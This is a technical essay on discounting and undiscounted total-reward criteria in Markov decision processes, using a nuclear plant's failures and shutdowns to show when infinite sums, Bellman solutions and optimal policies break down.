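Discounting is also a poor way to account for the value of delay, because it makes the same delay worth less the later it happens. With γ = 0.99, postponing a failure from step 0 to step 69 reduces the discounted penalty by half of the full penalty. Postponing it from step 1,000 to step 1,069 reduces the discounted penalty by only about 0.00002 of the full penalty, although the plant produces the same amount of electricity during the extra 69 steps.

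Some reasons for preferring delay are harder to put into the rewards. A person killed by a failure at step 1,000 has lived a thousand steps longer than if it had happened today. Those steps can count as a benefit if the same people are at risk on both dates, but not if the later victims were born later and lose just as many years. Delay also gives engineers time to find and fix the fault. The failure is then no longer certain, so this advantage belongs in the transition probabilities.

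After these corrections, the objection is only a preference for the later of two failures with the same losses to victims, electricity output and chances of prevention. The reactor case rules out this pure time preference. A modeller may not know all the benefits of delay, which is a reason to estimate them roughly, but it doesn't support any particular discount factor.

### The chance that the process survives

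Discounting is compatible with treating a failure as equally bad at any time if γ is the probability that the process survives to the next step. If an outside event such as a flood may end the process after any step, whatever the operator does, the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum. A failure at step 10,000 is still as bad as one at step 1, but the plant is less likely to be running by then. If floods close the plant with probability 0.01 at each step, the loss of 0.091 for the fault with a hazard of 0.001 is the true probability that the plant fails before a flood closes it. Leaving that fault alone then becomes the safer choice.

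This justification requires a realistic value of γ. With daily steps, γ = 0.99 means the plant survives for 100 days on average. A plant with an average life of forty years, or 14,600 days, has γ ≈ 0.99993. With this value, a failure at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.93 instead of 0.00004. The probability that leaving the fault in place leads to a failure is then about 0.94.

The justification also fails if the operator can affect the plant's survival. Suppose a wall would reduce the probability of closure by flooding from 0.01 to 0.001 per step. The plant would last longer, so the probability that the unrepaired fault ever causes a failure would rise from 0.091 to 0.5. A calculation with γ fixed at 0.99 would give 0.091 with or without the wall. The operator might therefore build the wall to gain more years of electricity without noticing that it makes the repair necessary. A model that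 included the flood in its transition probabilities would account for the higher probability of failure.

### Money and nuclear regulation

Another argument for discounting is that money earns interest. At 7% a year, a company that invests $1 million today can pay for a safety device that will cost $5.43 million in 25 years. This is a good reason to discount future monetary costs. Spending money on a precaution now also has an opportunity cost, because the money could have earned interest and paid for more protection later.

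This reasoning extends to accidents only under further assumptions. If the price of preventing a failure stays the same, investing the money and spending it in 25 years could prevent 5.43 times as many failures. Even someone who regards all failures as equally bad might then be right to wait. But some precautions are possible only now, and the price of others may rise. The calculation should include the investment return as a consequence of waiting, but that return doesn't make the later injuries less serious.

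The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission discounts averted accidents when it compares the costs and benefits of proposed rules. Its analysts first convert radiation doses and property damage into dollars. *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* sets a discount rate of 7% a year after inflation and requires a second calculation at 3% to see whether the rate affects the result. For effects spanning more than 100 years, analysts use 3% instead of 7% and show each year's costs and benefits without discounting. These rates come from Circular A-4 of the US Office of Management and Budget and change if the circular does.

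This version of the guidelines is a draft final text in the NRC's *SECY-18-0042* (2018). The NRC still reports net benefits at discount rates of both 7% and 3% in a more recent analysis of a proposed rule, which uses 2023 dollars.

One example in the guidelines concerns a plant with 25 years left to run. A new rule would reduce the risk to the public from accidents by an amount worth $10,000 a year. The undiscounted benefit is $250,000. At 7%, with continuous discounting, it is

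$10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.07 × 25))/0.07 ≈ $118,000.

The same formula gives about $176,000 at 3%. If the rule cost $150,000 today, it would be worthwhile at 3% or without discounting, but not at 7%. In another example, a rule reduces the yearly probability of a $1 billion accident by 1 in 100,000, starting in five years and lasting for twenty. Discounting at 7% lowers the benefit from $200,000 to $75,800. The guidelines assume that the real cost of the accident is the same every year, so the drop in benefit comes entirely from discounting.

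These rates are far lower than those implied by γ = 0.99 with daily steps. A rate of 7% a year corresponds to a daily discount factor of about 0.99981. The weight of a failure still becomes small over long periods:

| Time until the failure | Weight at 7% a year | Weight at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 25 years | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 40 years | 0.067 | 0.31 |
| 100 years | 0.0012 | 0.052 |

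The NRC requires adequate protection of public health and safety regardless of cost, so the discount rate matters mainly for safety improvements beyond that level.

### Stable computation

A discount factor below 1 makes the Bellman equation easier to solve and also makes it possible to stop a simulation early. If no reward is larger than 1 in absolute value, everything from step n onwards contributes at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, this is less than 0.01 once n reaches 917. A simulation of 917 steps is therefore long enough to estimate every discounted score to within 0.01, apart from random error, but it cannot include a failure at step 1,000.

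Discounting also reduces random error. Suppose that a plant fails with probability 0.001 at each of 2,000 steps, independently of earlier failures, and returns to service each time. The number of failures has a variance of 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 2.0. With γ = 0.99, the variance of the discounted loss is about 0.05. A program that learns from a limited number of simulated runs can therefore estimate the discounted loss with a smaller absolute error, but the discounted loss is a different quantity from the number of failures.

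This can make a low discount factor useful even if the true aim is undiscounted. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* cites a 2008 result by Petrik and Scherrer for problems where most rewards are zero, as in the reactor case. Lowering γ moves the optimal policy away from the intended one, but it can reduce the error in the estimated values enough to give a better policy overall.

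### Training with and without discounting

Li and colleagues tested this trade-off in 2022 with simulated robots in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. One task was to visit 15 zones as quickly as possible, and another was to turn six zones the same colour. In a third task, each of 15 zones had its own deadline, and the episode ended when the robot missed a deadline. The third task resembles the single-failure version of the reactor case because a missed deadline prevents all further rewards.

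Li and colleagues trained the robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, using discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and compared the undiscounted scores in every case. Ordinary PPO did worse on all three tasks when trained without discounting, particularly on the one with deadlines. They attribute this to the variance of the undiscounted sum, which grew sharply with episode length.

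They then modified PPO so that it estimated the variance of the future total as well as its mean, and learned more cautiously where the variance was high. On the task with deadlines, the modified algorithm without discounting averaged an undiscounted score of 16.19, compared with 14.15 for ordinary PPO with γ = 0.99. Each average covered 500 runs, with five trained policies each tested on 100 random layouts. The modification alone doesn't explain the improvement, because it didn't help when γ was 0.99.

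When Li and colleagues compared discounted scores instead, the order reversed, with ordinary PPO scoring 1.12 and the modified algorithm 0.67. The robots trained with discounting were better at the discounted task, but that was not the intended task. In one layout, the deadlines for two zones were about to expire. The robots trained without discounting went straight to those zones, while those trained with γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most soon failed.

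The advantage appeared only in the task with deadlines. On the other two tasks, the modified algorithm and ordinary PPO had almost the same undiscounted scores. They scored 23.36 and 23.48 respectively when visiting zones, and 16.33 and 16.45 when matching colours. Discounted training also generally needed less experience to reach a given level of performance.

In 2026, Georgiev and colleagues tested undiscounted learning on simpler problems, in which a robot crosses a grid with obstacles and stops at the goal. They used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total cost of each action in each state. On one typical grid with fully predictable moves, all 100 training runs found the correct cost from every position when 90% of the robot's choices were exploratory. When the robot always chose the action that looked best, all the runs found the correct cost from the starting position, but none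 found it from every position.

Randomness made learning much harder. Q-learning could still find the correct costs when each move went as intended with probability 0.999, but not when the probability was 0.99, even after 10,000 episodes. Value iteration could still calculate the undiscounted costs when the transition probabilities were known.

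## Why an undiscounted infinite sum can fail to rank policies

The undiscounted totals in these experiments were finite because every episode ended. A plant that keeps returning to service has no last step, so its total is the limit of the sum of the rewards over the first n steps as n grows. This limit may be infinite or may not exist. Even if every policy has a finite total, there may be no best policy, or the Bellman equation may fail to identify the best one.

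### Infinite totals

Suppose plant A fails at every 10th step and plant B at every 1,000th. After a million steps, A has failed 100,000 times and B 1,000 times. But both running totals fall without limit, so both undiscounted sums are minus infinity and B does not rank above A. Even if an operator prevented the first million failures at plant A, or any other finite number, its total would still be minus infinity.

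Without discounting, a policy's total value is typically infinite, according to *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017). *Infinite-Horizon Problems* (LaValle, 2020) describes this as the normal result when nothing ends the process. Boutilier and colleagues say that any policy could then be arbitrarily good or bad if it ran for long enough. The sum still ranks a plant that eventually stops failing above one that never stops.

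The total can be infinite even if failures become rare. Suppose engineers learn from experience, so the probability of failure at step t is 1/(t + 1). The expected number of failures is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, although it is only about 14.4 after a million steps. If the probability falls faster, as 1/(t + 1)², the expected number over the whole future is about 1.64.

Benefits can make the total plus infinity. If each step of running is worth 0.0001, a plant that fails once and then runs forever has the same infinite total as a plant that never fails.

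### Running totals that never settle

If every reward is 0 or −1, the running total can only fall or stay level, so it either settles at a finite value or goes to minus infinity. If rewards can also be positive, the total may do neither. Suppose a plant alternates at each step between producing electricity, with a reward of +1, and failing, with a reward of −1. Its running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which have no limit.

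Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, handle this by using the limit superior of the running total of expected costs, which is roughly the highest level the total keeps returning to. They add that their results also hold for the limit inferior, the lowest such level. For the alternating plant, the running total of rewards keeps returning to 0 and to 1. Scored by its lowest level, this plant is worse than one that earns 0.5 once and nothing afterwards, but scored by its highest level it is better, so the ranking depends on which limit we use.

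These scores also don't add up across plants. Suppose a second plant has the rewards −1, +1, −1, +1, …, so its running total alternates between −1 and 0. Together the two plants earn 0 at every step, so their combined total is 0. But their separate scores add up to −1 if we use the lowest levels and +1 if we use the highest.

Dividing by the number of steps gives the alternating plant a long-run average of 0, but some streams have no long-run average either. In an example from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. If a plant failed at every step in the stretches of ones and at no other step, its failure rate to date would swing forever between about one third and two thirds.

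### Totals that depend on the order

Suppose a plant's output and the harm from its failures both shrink as its fuel runs down, so that the rewards are +1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4, …. The running totals approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, but the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. Such a series is called conditionally convergent because its sum is finite only when gains and losses offset each other. A series is absolutely convergent if its sum is still finite after every minus sign becomes a plus.

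Now suppose the same gains and losses occur in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Combining each gain with the loss right after it turns the reordered series into 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series. The total drops from about 0.693 to 0.347, although every gain and every loss still occurs exactly once.

Bernhard Riemann proved that we can rearrange any conditionally convergent series to give any total, or to go to plus or minus infinity. To get −1, for example, we take losses until the running total is below −1, then gains until it is above −1, and repeat. Here the order begins with four losses, the gain of 1, 27 more losses, and the gain of 1/3. We can always cross −1 again because the remaining gains and the remaining losses each still add up to infinity. Each overshoot is no larger than the last term used,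 and the terms shrink to zero, so the running total approaches −1.

These streams all contain exactly the same gains and losses, so anyone who says that timing is irrelevant must count them as equally good, but their undiscounted sums differ. The earlier argument for equal weights relied only on swapping two steps at a time. Any finite number of swaps leaves the total unchanged, because the running totals match again from the last swapped step onward, but rearranging infinitely many steps can change it.

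The order of rewards can affect their total even when the rewards don't shrink. The streams +1, −1, +1, −1, … and +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, … both contain infinitely many gains and failures, but the first has no total and the second goes to plus infinity. If there are only failures, rearranging them can't change the total.

### Random totals

A policy's score is the expected value of its total reward, which can be undefined even when every possible total is finite. Suppose a plant runs for 2ᵏ steps with probability 1/2ᵏ, where k can be 1, 2, 3 and so on. If k is even, it earns +1 at every step, and if k is odd, it fails at every step, earning −1 each time. The possible totals are −2, +4, −8, +16, …. Multiplying each total by its probability gives −1, +1, −1, +1, …, so the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite and the score is undefined.

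*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) adds up expected gains and expected losses separately, and defines the expected total only if at least one is finite. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, requires a finite upper limit on the expected total across all policies, and points out that bounded rewards don't guarantee this.

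Adding up gains and losses separately can leave the total undefined even in a fairly clear case. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) gives the stream +2, −1, +2, −1, …, with running totals 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, …. The running totals tend to plus infinity, but the gains alone sum to plus infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, so combining the two sums gives no defined total.

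The expected total can also depend on whether the limit is taken before or after the expectation. Suppose that at each step a plant either earns +1 or fails and receives −1, with equal probability, and that a regulator closes it for good as soon as failures outnumber productive steps. The running total at closure is −1. This random total eventually reaches −1 with probability 1, so the expected final total is −1. But the expected reward at each step is 0, so the expected running total is 0 after any number of steps, and the limit of that expectation is also 0.

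After 100 steps, about 92% of such plants have closed with a total of −1. The other 8% are still running with an average total of about +11.6, which balances the losses. Over time, fewer plants are still running, but their average total grows enough to keep offsetting the losses.

A plant that never starts scores 0. That makes it better than this plant if we use the expected final total, but equally good if we use the limit of the expected running totals, as Bertsekas and Yu do. If we add up gains and losses separately, this plant has no score. When every reward is 0 or −1, the expected total always exists, though it may be minus infinity, and all three methods agree.

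### No best time to shut down

Suppose a plant must shut down eventually and the operator can choose when. The longer the staff prepare, the better the shutdown goes, so a shutdown completed at step n earns n/(n + 1), while never shutting down earns 0. Shutting down at step 9 earns 0.9, and shutting down at step 99 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so every shutdown date is worse than the next one. An operator who keeps waiting for this reason never shuts down and earns 0, the lowest possible score.

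Policies can score as close to 1 as we like, but none reaches 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the same rewards to show the effect of lengthening a finite horizon. If only the first m steps count, the agent does best to act at step m. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it never acts. The paper summarizes this as "immortal agents are lazy". Pitis's axiom of horizon continuity rules out this kind of jump.

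Discounting also gives the problem a solution, but the best step then depends on the discount factor. Steps 9 and 10 tie for best when γ = 0.99, and steps 99 and 100 tie when γ = 0.9999.

There may be no best policy even if the operator isn't postponing anything. Bertsekas and Yu mention the blackmailer's problem, which we can restate for a reactor. At each step the operator chooses an output u, greater than 0 and at most 1, and the regulator then closes the plant for good with probability u². With a constant output u, the plant runs for 1/u² steps on average, so its expected total output is 1/u. An output of 0.1 gives an expected total of 10, and an output of 0.01 gives 100. No stationary policy is best, because a smaller positive output always gives a larger expected total, but an output of 0 produces nothing. If the operator instead reduces the output over time, to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so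 on, the plant has an even chance of never being closed, and the expected total is infinite.

If no reward is positive and there are finitely many actions in each state, a best policy does exist. Waiting forever is then at least as good as the limit of waiting longer and longer before shutting down, because the shutdown can only add to the loss. But the best policy may therefore be to wait forever.

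### A good event that never comes

Suppose the plant's condition requires a shutdown but the rules set no deadline. An operator who postpones it forever never fails at any particular step, because there is always time to do it later. The reward stream is therefore 0, 0, 0, …, the same as for an operator who shuts down correctly. The failure is a property of the whole infinite sequence, so there is no step at which to subtract 1.

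Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. A finite record is enough to show that an operator has violated a safety requirement, for example by letting the reactor overheat at step 500. No finite record can show a violation of a liveness requirement with no deadline, because the good event could still come later.

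One remedy is to set a deadline, so a shutdown that never happens counts as a failure at a definite step. Another is to add a small penalty for each step of delay, which makes endless postponement infinitely bad but makes a late shutdown worse than an early one. A reward of +1 for completing the shutdown avoids that side effect, because the undiscounted sum is 1 no matter when the shutdown happens and 0 if it never does.

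This reward is not enough if the good event must keep happening. Suppose the operator must keep testing the emergency shutdown system forever, and each test earns +1. A policy certain to keep testing forever has an infinite expected total. So does a policy with a 60% chance of testing forever and a 40% chance of breaking the test equipment before the first test.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* solves this with eventual discounting, which gives successive tests the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, however much time passes between them. If γ = 0.99, an endless series of tests scores 1/(1 − γ) = 100, whether the tests happen at every step or every thousand steps. A series that stops after ten tests scores about 9.6.

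For a single shutdown, we can count every step after it as good. Eventual discounting then gives 100 for a shutdown on any date and 0 for endless postponement. It doesn't solve the problem with n/(n + 1), because it measures only whether the shutdown happens, not how well it goes.

Ordinary discounting can rank the wrong testing policy higher. Suppose a reliable policy tests at every second step forever, while a risky one tests at every step but has a 40% chance of breaking the equipment before the first test. With γ = 0.99, ordinary discounting gives the reliable policy 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3 and the risky one 0.6 × 100 = 60. Eventual discounting gives them 100 and 60, so it ranks the reliable policy higher.

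Stopping after many tests can still score almost as well as never stopping. A policy that always stops after 1,000 tests scores about 99.996, while a policy with a 99.9% chance of testing forever and a 0.1% chance of never testing scores 99.9. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* proves a limit on this error. Let m be the largest expected number of good events, under any policy, in runs that do not meet the requirement. The chosen policy's probability of success is then at most 2m × ln(1/γ) below the best possible. If m is 10, this is about 0.2 for γ = 0.99 and 0.002 for γ = 0.9999. With finitely many states and actions, m is finite and the error disappears as γ approaches 1. But m may be infinite if there are infinitely many policies, and the limit then guarantees nothing.

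### Too many solutions to the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation can fail even in a tiny model where every policy has a finite score. Suppose that waiting is free and leaves the plant as it is, while shutting down carries a penalty c and ends the process. Without discounting, the value v of the running plant must satisfy

v = max(v, −c).

Every v ≥ −c solves the equation, so if c = 0.1, then −0.1, −0.05, 0 and 7 are all solutions. The true value is 0, which the operator gets by waiting forever. Setting the values of the absorbing states to 0 was enough in the three-state plant, but it doesn't help here because the ambiguity is in the value of the running plant.

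*Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) works through the same example in terms of costs. Value iteration starting from −1 moves to −0.1 and stays there, and starting from −0.05 it doesn't move. It finds the true value only if it starts at that value. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the actions that look best, is also unreliable. If it starts with the policy of shutting down, it gives the running plant a value of −0.1, so waiting and shutting down both appear to be worth −0.1 and it may never switch.

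Of these solutions, −0.1 is the best value the operator can achieve with a policy that is certain to shut the plant down, and 0 is the best with any policy. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) shows that in problems with infinitely many states, too, all solutions within a suitable class lie between the two corresponding values.

Knowing the correct value may not be enough to choose the right action. If completing the shutdown earns +1 instead of a penalty, the equation is v = max(v, 1) and the true value is 1. Shutting down is then worth 1, and so is waiting, because the operator can still shut down later. An operator who always picks an action with the highest value may therefore wait forever and earn nothing. Discounting would break the tie by reducing the value of waiting one step from 1 to γ.

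Eventual discounting can have the same problem. If the test equipment has broken permanently, no more tests can happen, so there is no further reward or discounting and the equation is again V = V. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) examines similar rewards and proves that the correct solution is the only one if we set the value of all such states to 0.

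The equation can also have too few solutions. If each step of waiting earns 0.0001, then v = max(v + 0.0001, −c) has no finite solution, because the true value is infinite. Bertsekas and Yu show that when some rewards are positive and others negative, and transitions are random, the true optimal values can be finite but not satisfy the Bellman equation.

### Defining, comparing and optimising

Some of these six breakdowns leave a policy without a definite value, some prevent a sensible comparison between values, and some make the best policy difficult or impossible to find. Dependence on order is a problem of comparison, because two streams with the same gains and losses can each have a definite total and still rank differently. Three of the six cannot occur in the original reactor case, where no reward is positive.

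| Breakdown | Stage affected | Possible if no reward is positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite totals | Comparing policies | Yes, if failures can repeat |
| Running totals that never settle | Defining the value | No |
| Dependence on order | Comparing policies | No |
| Undefined or conflicting expectations | Defining the value | No |
| No best policy | Finding an optimum | Only with infinitely many actions |
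| Too many Bellman solutions | Finding an optimum | Yes |

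## Conditions under which the undiscounted sum is well defined

Suppose that an operator can shut down a running plant at any time, and that a shutdown now fails with probability 0.02. One more step of maintenance carries a 0.001 probability of failure but lowers the probability that a shutdown fails to 0.005. Further steps carry the same risk and bring no further improvement. In the single-failure version, the undiscounted score of a policy is minus its probability of failure. The score is therefore −0.02 for shutting down now, −(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.005) = −0.005995 for one step of maintenance followed by shutdown, and −1 for running the plant forever, since it then fails with probability 1.

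The undiscounted sum is well defined here, even though the plant has no fixed end date and one policy never shuts it down. Several kinds of extra structure can ensure that the sum is well defined, but each excludes some plants.

### A known end date

The simplest case is a known lifetime. If the plant's licence has N steps left and nothing counts after that, the sum has N terms and is finite. Calculating backward from the last step then finds the best policy. This works even if some steps have no best action, for example because the operator can choose from infinitely many settings. Feinberg explains in *Total Reward Criteria* that it is enough to choose an action within ε/N of the best at each step, because the N shortfalls add up to at most ε. With 100 steps left and a tolerance of 0.01, each choice may fall short by up to 0.0001.

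However, the best action then depends on the time left. If the plant above has six steps left, running it to the end fails with probability 1 − 0.999⁶ ≈ 0.005985, slightly less than the 0.005995 for maintaining it and then shutting it down. With seven steps left, running it to the end fails with probability about 0.006979. The operator therefore maintains the plant and shuts it down if at least seven steps are left, and otherwise runs it to the end.

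The second plan scores better only because the sum stops while the plant is still running, which leaves out any later failure. One remedy is a final reward that depends on the plant's condition at the end. If someone will still have to shut down a maintained plant after the end date, the final reward should be −0.005. Running a maintained plant for one more step then has an expected loss of 0.005995, compared with 0.005 for shutting it down, so delaying the shutdown no longer improves the score at any date. But choosing the final reward requires estimating what happens after the end date, which brings back the infinite-horizon problem.

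### Rewards of one sign

If no reward is positive, the undiscounted sum always exists, though it may be minus infinity. Researchers call such a model negative, and they call a model with no negative rewards positive. The reactor case is negative. The standard early works are Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966) and David Blackwell's 1967 paper on positive models.

Both allowed the states and the actions to form Borel sets, a broad class that includes intervals of real numbers, so a state can be an exact temperature. According to Feinberg, they found that there may then be no policy that comes within ε of the best from every starting state. But for any probability distribution over starting states, some policy does so from all of them except a set with probability zero. A technical restriction on policies causes this difficulty, and later authors relaxed it.

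Strauch also proved that a negative model has an optimal stationary policy if there are finitely many actions. With infinitely many actions, stationary policies can be much worse than others. Suppose an operator must keep a plant running forever and can make the hazard at each step as small as desired, but never zero. If the hazard is 0.005 at the first step and halves at each later step, the total probability of failure is below 0.01. By starting with a smaller hazard, the operator can bring this probability as close to 0 as desired. A stationary policy has the same positive hazard at every step, so it is certain to fail and scores −1.

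Feinberg reports that with countably many states (states we can number 1, 2, 3, …), this is the only kind of situation where stationary policies fall short. Such a situation requires a state whose best attainable value is 0 but where every action gives up some of that value.

In positive models, Blackwell proved that if the best expected totals are bounded above, then for any given distribution over starting states, some stationary policy comes within ε of the best on average. Without that bound, this may fail. Suppose that a plant in condition n can shut down and earn 2ⁿ − 1, or run for another step. If it runs, it reaches condition n + 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise it closes and earns nothing. Waiting k steps before shutting down has an expected reward of 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ, so the least upper bound on the expected reward is 2ⁿ. A stationary policy earns nothing unless it shuts the plant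 down in some condition, and in that condition it earns exactly 1 less than this bound.

The shortfall can still be small as a proportion of the best value. If the operator shuts down only in condition 10 or above, the policy earns at least 1,023/1,024 of the best value from every condition. Donald Ornstein proved that in any positive model with countably many states, a stationary policy can achieve any given proportion below 1 of the best value from every state. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, extended the result to Borel sets, for almost every starting state, though Feinberg notes that Schäl and Sudderth later found a correctable gap in the proof. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, proved for Borel sets that if a positive model has an optimal policy, then a stationary policy is optimal from almost every starting state.

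### The largest non-positive solution

The Bellman equation can have many solutions without discounting, but the sign of the rewards determines which one is correct. In a negative model, where no reward is positive, the correct solution is the largest one that is not positive in any state.

When there are finitely many actions, the true value is the largest solution of the optimality equation that is nowhere positive. Let W be any such solution, and let the policy be to always take an action that achieves the maximum in the equation for W. For every n, W at the starting state equals the expected reward over the first n steps plus the expected value of W at the state reached. That last term is never positive, so W at the starting state is at most the expected reward over n steps. This holds for every n, so W is at most the policy's undiscounted score, which is at most the true value. The true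 value is itself a non-positive solution, so it is the largest one.

In the earlier example of a plant that could wait without penalty or shut down with a penalty of 0.1, the largest non-positive solution is 0, the correct value. The same argument with the true value in place of W proves that taking a best action in every state is optimal in a negative model. In a positive model, the correct value is the smallest non-negative solution, and taking a best action in every state may not be optimal, as when an operator keeps postponing a shutdown that would give a reward of +1.

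The maintained plant needs no such rule. Its value v must satisfy

v = max(−0.005, −0.001 + 0.999v),

and −0.005 is the only solution. Value iteration starting from 0 gives −0.001, −0.001999 and so on to about −0.00499 after five rounds, then −0.005 from the sixth round onwards. These are also the values for a maintained plant with one, two, three or more steps left and no final reward.

With infinitely many actions, value iteration from 0 can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose an operator must choose a date for a shutdown that is certain to fail. After n rounds, value iteration accounts for only the next n steps, and the operator can always choose a later date. The starting state therefore keeps the value 0 in every round, although its true value is −1. The state reached by choosing any particular date does get the value −1 after enough rounds. In the limit, all of these states have the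 value −1, so applying the Bellman equation once more gives the starting state its correct value. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that continuing past the limit always eventually gives the correct values in Strauch's model, though it may require passing several limits.

### Limiting only the gains

A model of a plant that earns money from electricity and loses money from failures has rewards of both signs, so it is neither a positive nor a negative model. For such models, Feinberg's chapter uses the General Convergence Condition, which requires the expected sum of the positive rewards to be finite for every starting state and every policy. The expected losses may still add up to infinity, but the total is always defined because it is a finite amount minus a finite or infinite one.

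Negative models satisfy the condition because they have no gains. Positive models satisfy it if the expected total is finite under every policy. Discounted models with bounded rewards satisfy it because discounting keeps the sum of gains finite.

The condition excludes a plant that can earn 0.0001 per step forever. It also excludes the plant whose regulator closes it as soon as failures outnumber productive steps, because the expected time until closure and the expected sum of the gains are both infinite.

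Even under this condition there may be no best policy. For example, the shutdown that earns n/(n + 1) at step n has no best policy, though it meets the condition because its reward never exceeds 1. But Blackwell and Nikolai Krylov proved that some stationary policy is optimal when there are finitely many states and actions. Jan van der Wal proved that when there are countably many states and finitely many actions in each, stationary policies come arbitrarily close to the best score from any given starting state.

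In *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, Hordijk studies a stricter condition that also limits the losses. The total must be finite under every policy even when each loss is counted as a gain. The reactor case satisfies this condition if only one failure can occur, because the total loss is then at most 1, but not if failures can repeat with a constant hazard.

### Processes that are bound to end

A power plant can earn a reward for electricity at every step and still have a well-defined undiscounted total if it is bound to close. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* defines an absorbing model as one with an absorbing state and a number L such that the expected time to reach that state is at most L under every policy. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, every expected total lies between −RL and RL. It is enough to check the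 bound L for stationary deterministic policies.

For the plant with the maintenance step, L is 1,000, because running it indefinitely at a hazard of 0.001 gives an average life of 1,000 steps, and every other policy gives a shorter average life. The condition excludes any plant that could stay open forever, even if no sensible operator would allow that.

Shortest path problems need a weaker condition, because there a bad policy may wander forever. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, a paper from 1991, consider a random process that should reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost. Costs may be positive or negative. They call a stationary policy proper if it is certain to reach the destination eventually from every state, and improper otherwise. Their conditions are:

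- There are finitely many states. Each state has finitely many actions, or a closed and bounded range of actions on which costs and probabilities depend continuously.
- At least one stationary policy is proper.
- Every improper stationary policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

Under these conditions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and some stationary policy is optimal. Georgiev and colleagues' robot on the line of six positions meets the conditions, because walking to the goal is a proper policy and staying at position 0 gives a reward of −1 at every step forever.

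Requiring finitely many states excludes a plant whose hazard keeps changing indefinitely with age, because the state would have to include the age. Requiring a proper policy excludes the repeated-failure version if the plant can't be closed for good. The last condition excludes a plant that can wait at no cost, because waiting is then an improper policy with zero cost. This is why the Bellman equation had extra solutions. The theory also doesn't cover a plant that makes a profit by running forever. It does cover the plant with the maintenance step, because continued running eventually ends in failure, so every policy is proper.

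A program can in principle learn the optimal costs in the most commonly used versions of these problems without knowing the transition probabilities. *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* proves that Q-learning's estimates stay bounded, the missing step in a proof that they converge. However, Georgiev and colleagues' experiments with random moves showed that convergence may take very long.

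A hazard also determines when to stop preparing for a shutdown. Suppose each step of maintenance halves the probability that the shutdown fails, from 0.02 to 0.01, then to 0.005, and so on indefinitely. If maintenance carried no risk, every additional step would be an improvement, so there would be no best time to shut down. With a hazard of 0.001 per step, another step is worthwhile only if it lowers the shutdown risk by more than the hazard adds. The operator should shut down after four steps, when the overall probability of failure is about 0.00524, compared with 0.00549 after three steps and 0.00561 after five.

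### How fast the risk must fall

For a plant with no final shutdown, the undiscounted score in the repeated-failure version is finite exactly when the probabilities of failing at each step have a finite sum. Probabilities that approach zero can still have an infinite sum, as 1/(t + 1) does. Probabilities of 1/(t + 1)^p have a finite sum for any p greater than 1, but the sum grows quickly as p approaches 1. The expected number of failures is about 10.6 when p is 1.1, compared with 1.64 when p is 2.

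The same test applies to the single-failure version, with hazards in place of probabilities. The chance of never failing is the product (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…, where hₜ is the hazard at step t. If no hazard equals 1, the product is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. The table starts at step 1 because the hazards 1/(t + 1) and 1/(t + 1)² both equal 1 at step 0, which would make failure certain.

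| Hazard at step t | Expected failures (repeated-failure version) | Probability of ever failing (single-failure version) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | infinite | 1 |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 1 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.645 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 × 0.99ᵗ | 0.099 | 0.094 |

With a hazard of 1/(t + 1), a plant survives the first n steps with probability 1/(n + 1), so about one plant in a million survives a million steps. With a hazard of 1/(t + 1)², half of all plants never fail.

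If the expected number of failures is finite, then failures are certain to stop eventually. But failures can also be certain to stop when the expected number is infinite. For example, a plant might have a hidden defect that causes 2ᵏ failures with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The plant stops failing eventually whatever the value of k, but each value adds 1 to the expected number of failures, so the expected number is infinite.

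Few plants could meet this requirement, since engineers would have to keep reducing the risk forever. Shutting the plant down permanently is a simpler way to make the sum finite, because the hazard is zero from then on.

### Finite scores that tie

In the single-failure version, every policy has a score between −1 and 0, so the undiscounted sum is always well defined. However, it can give very different policies the same score. A plant with a constant hazard of 0.01 lasts 100 steps on average, and one with a constant hazard of 0.000001 lasts a million. Both are certain to fail eventually, so both score −1.

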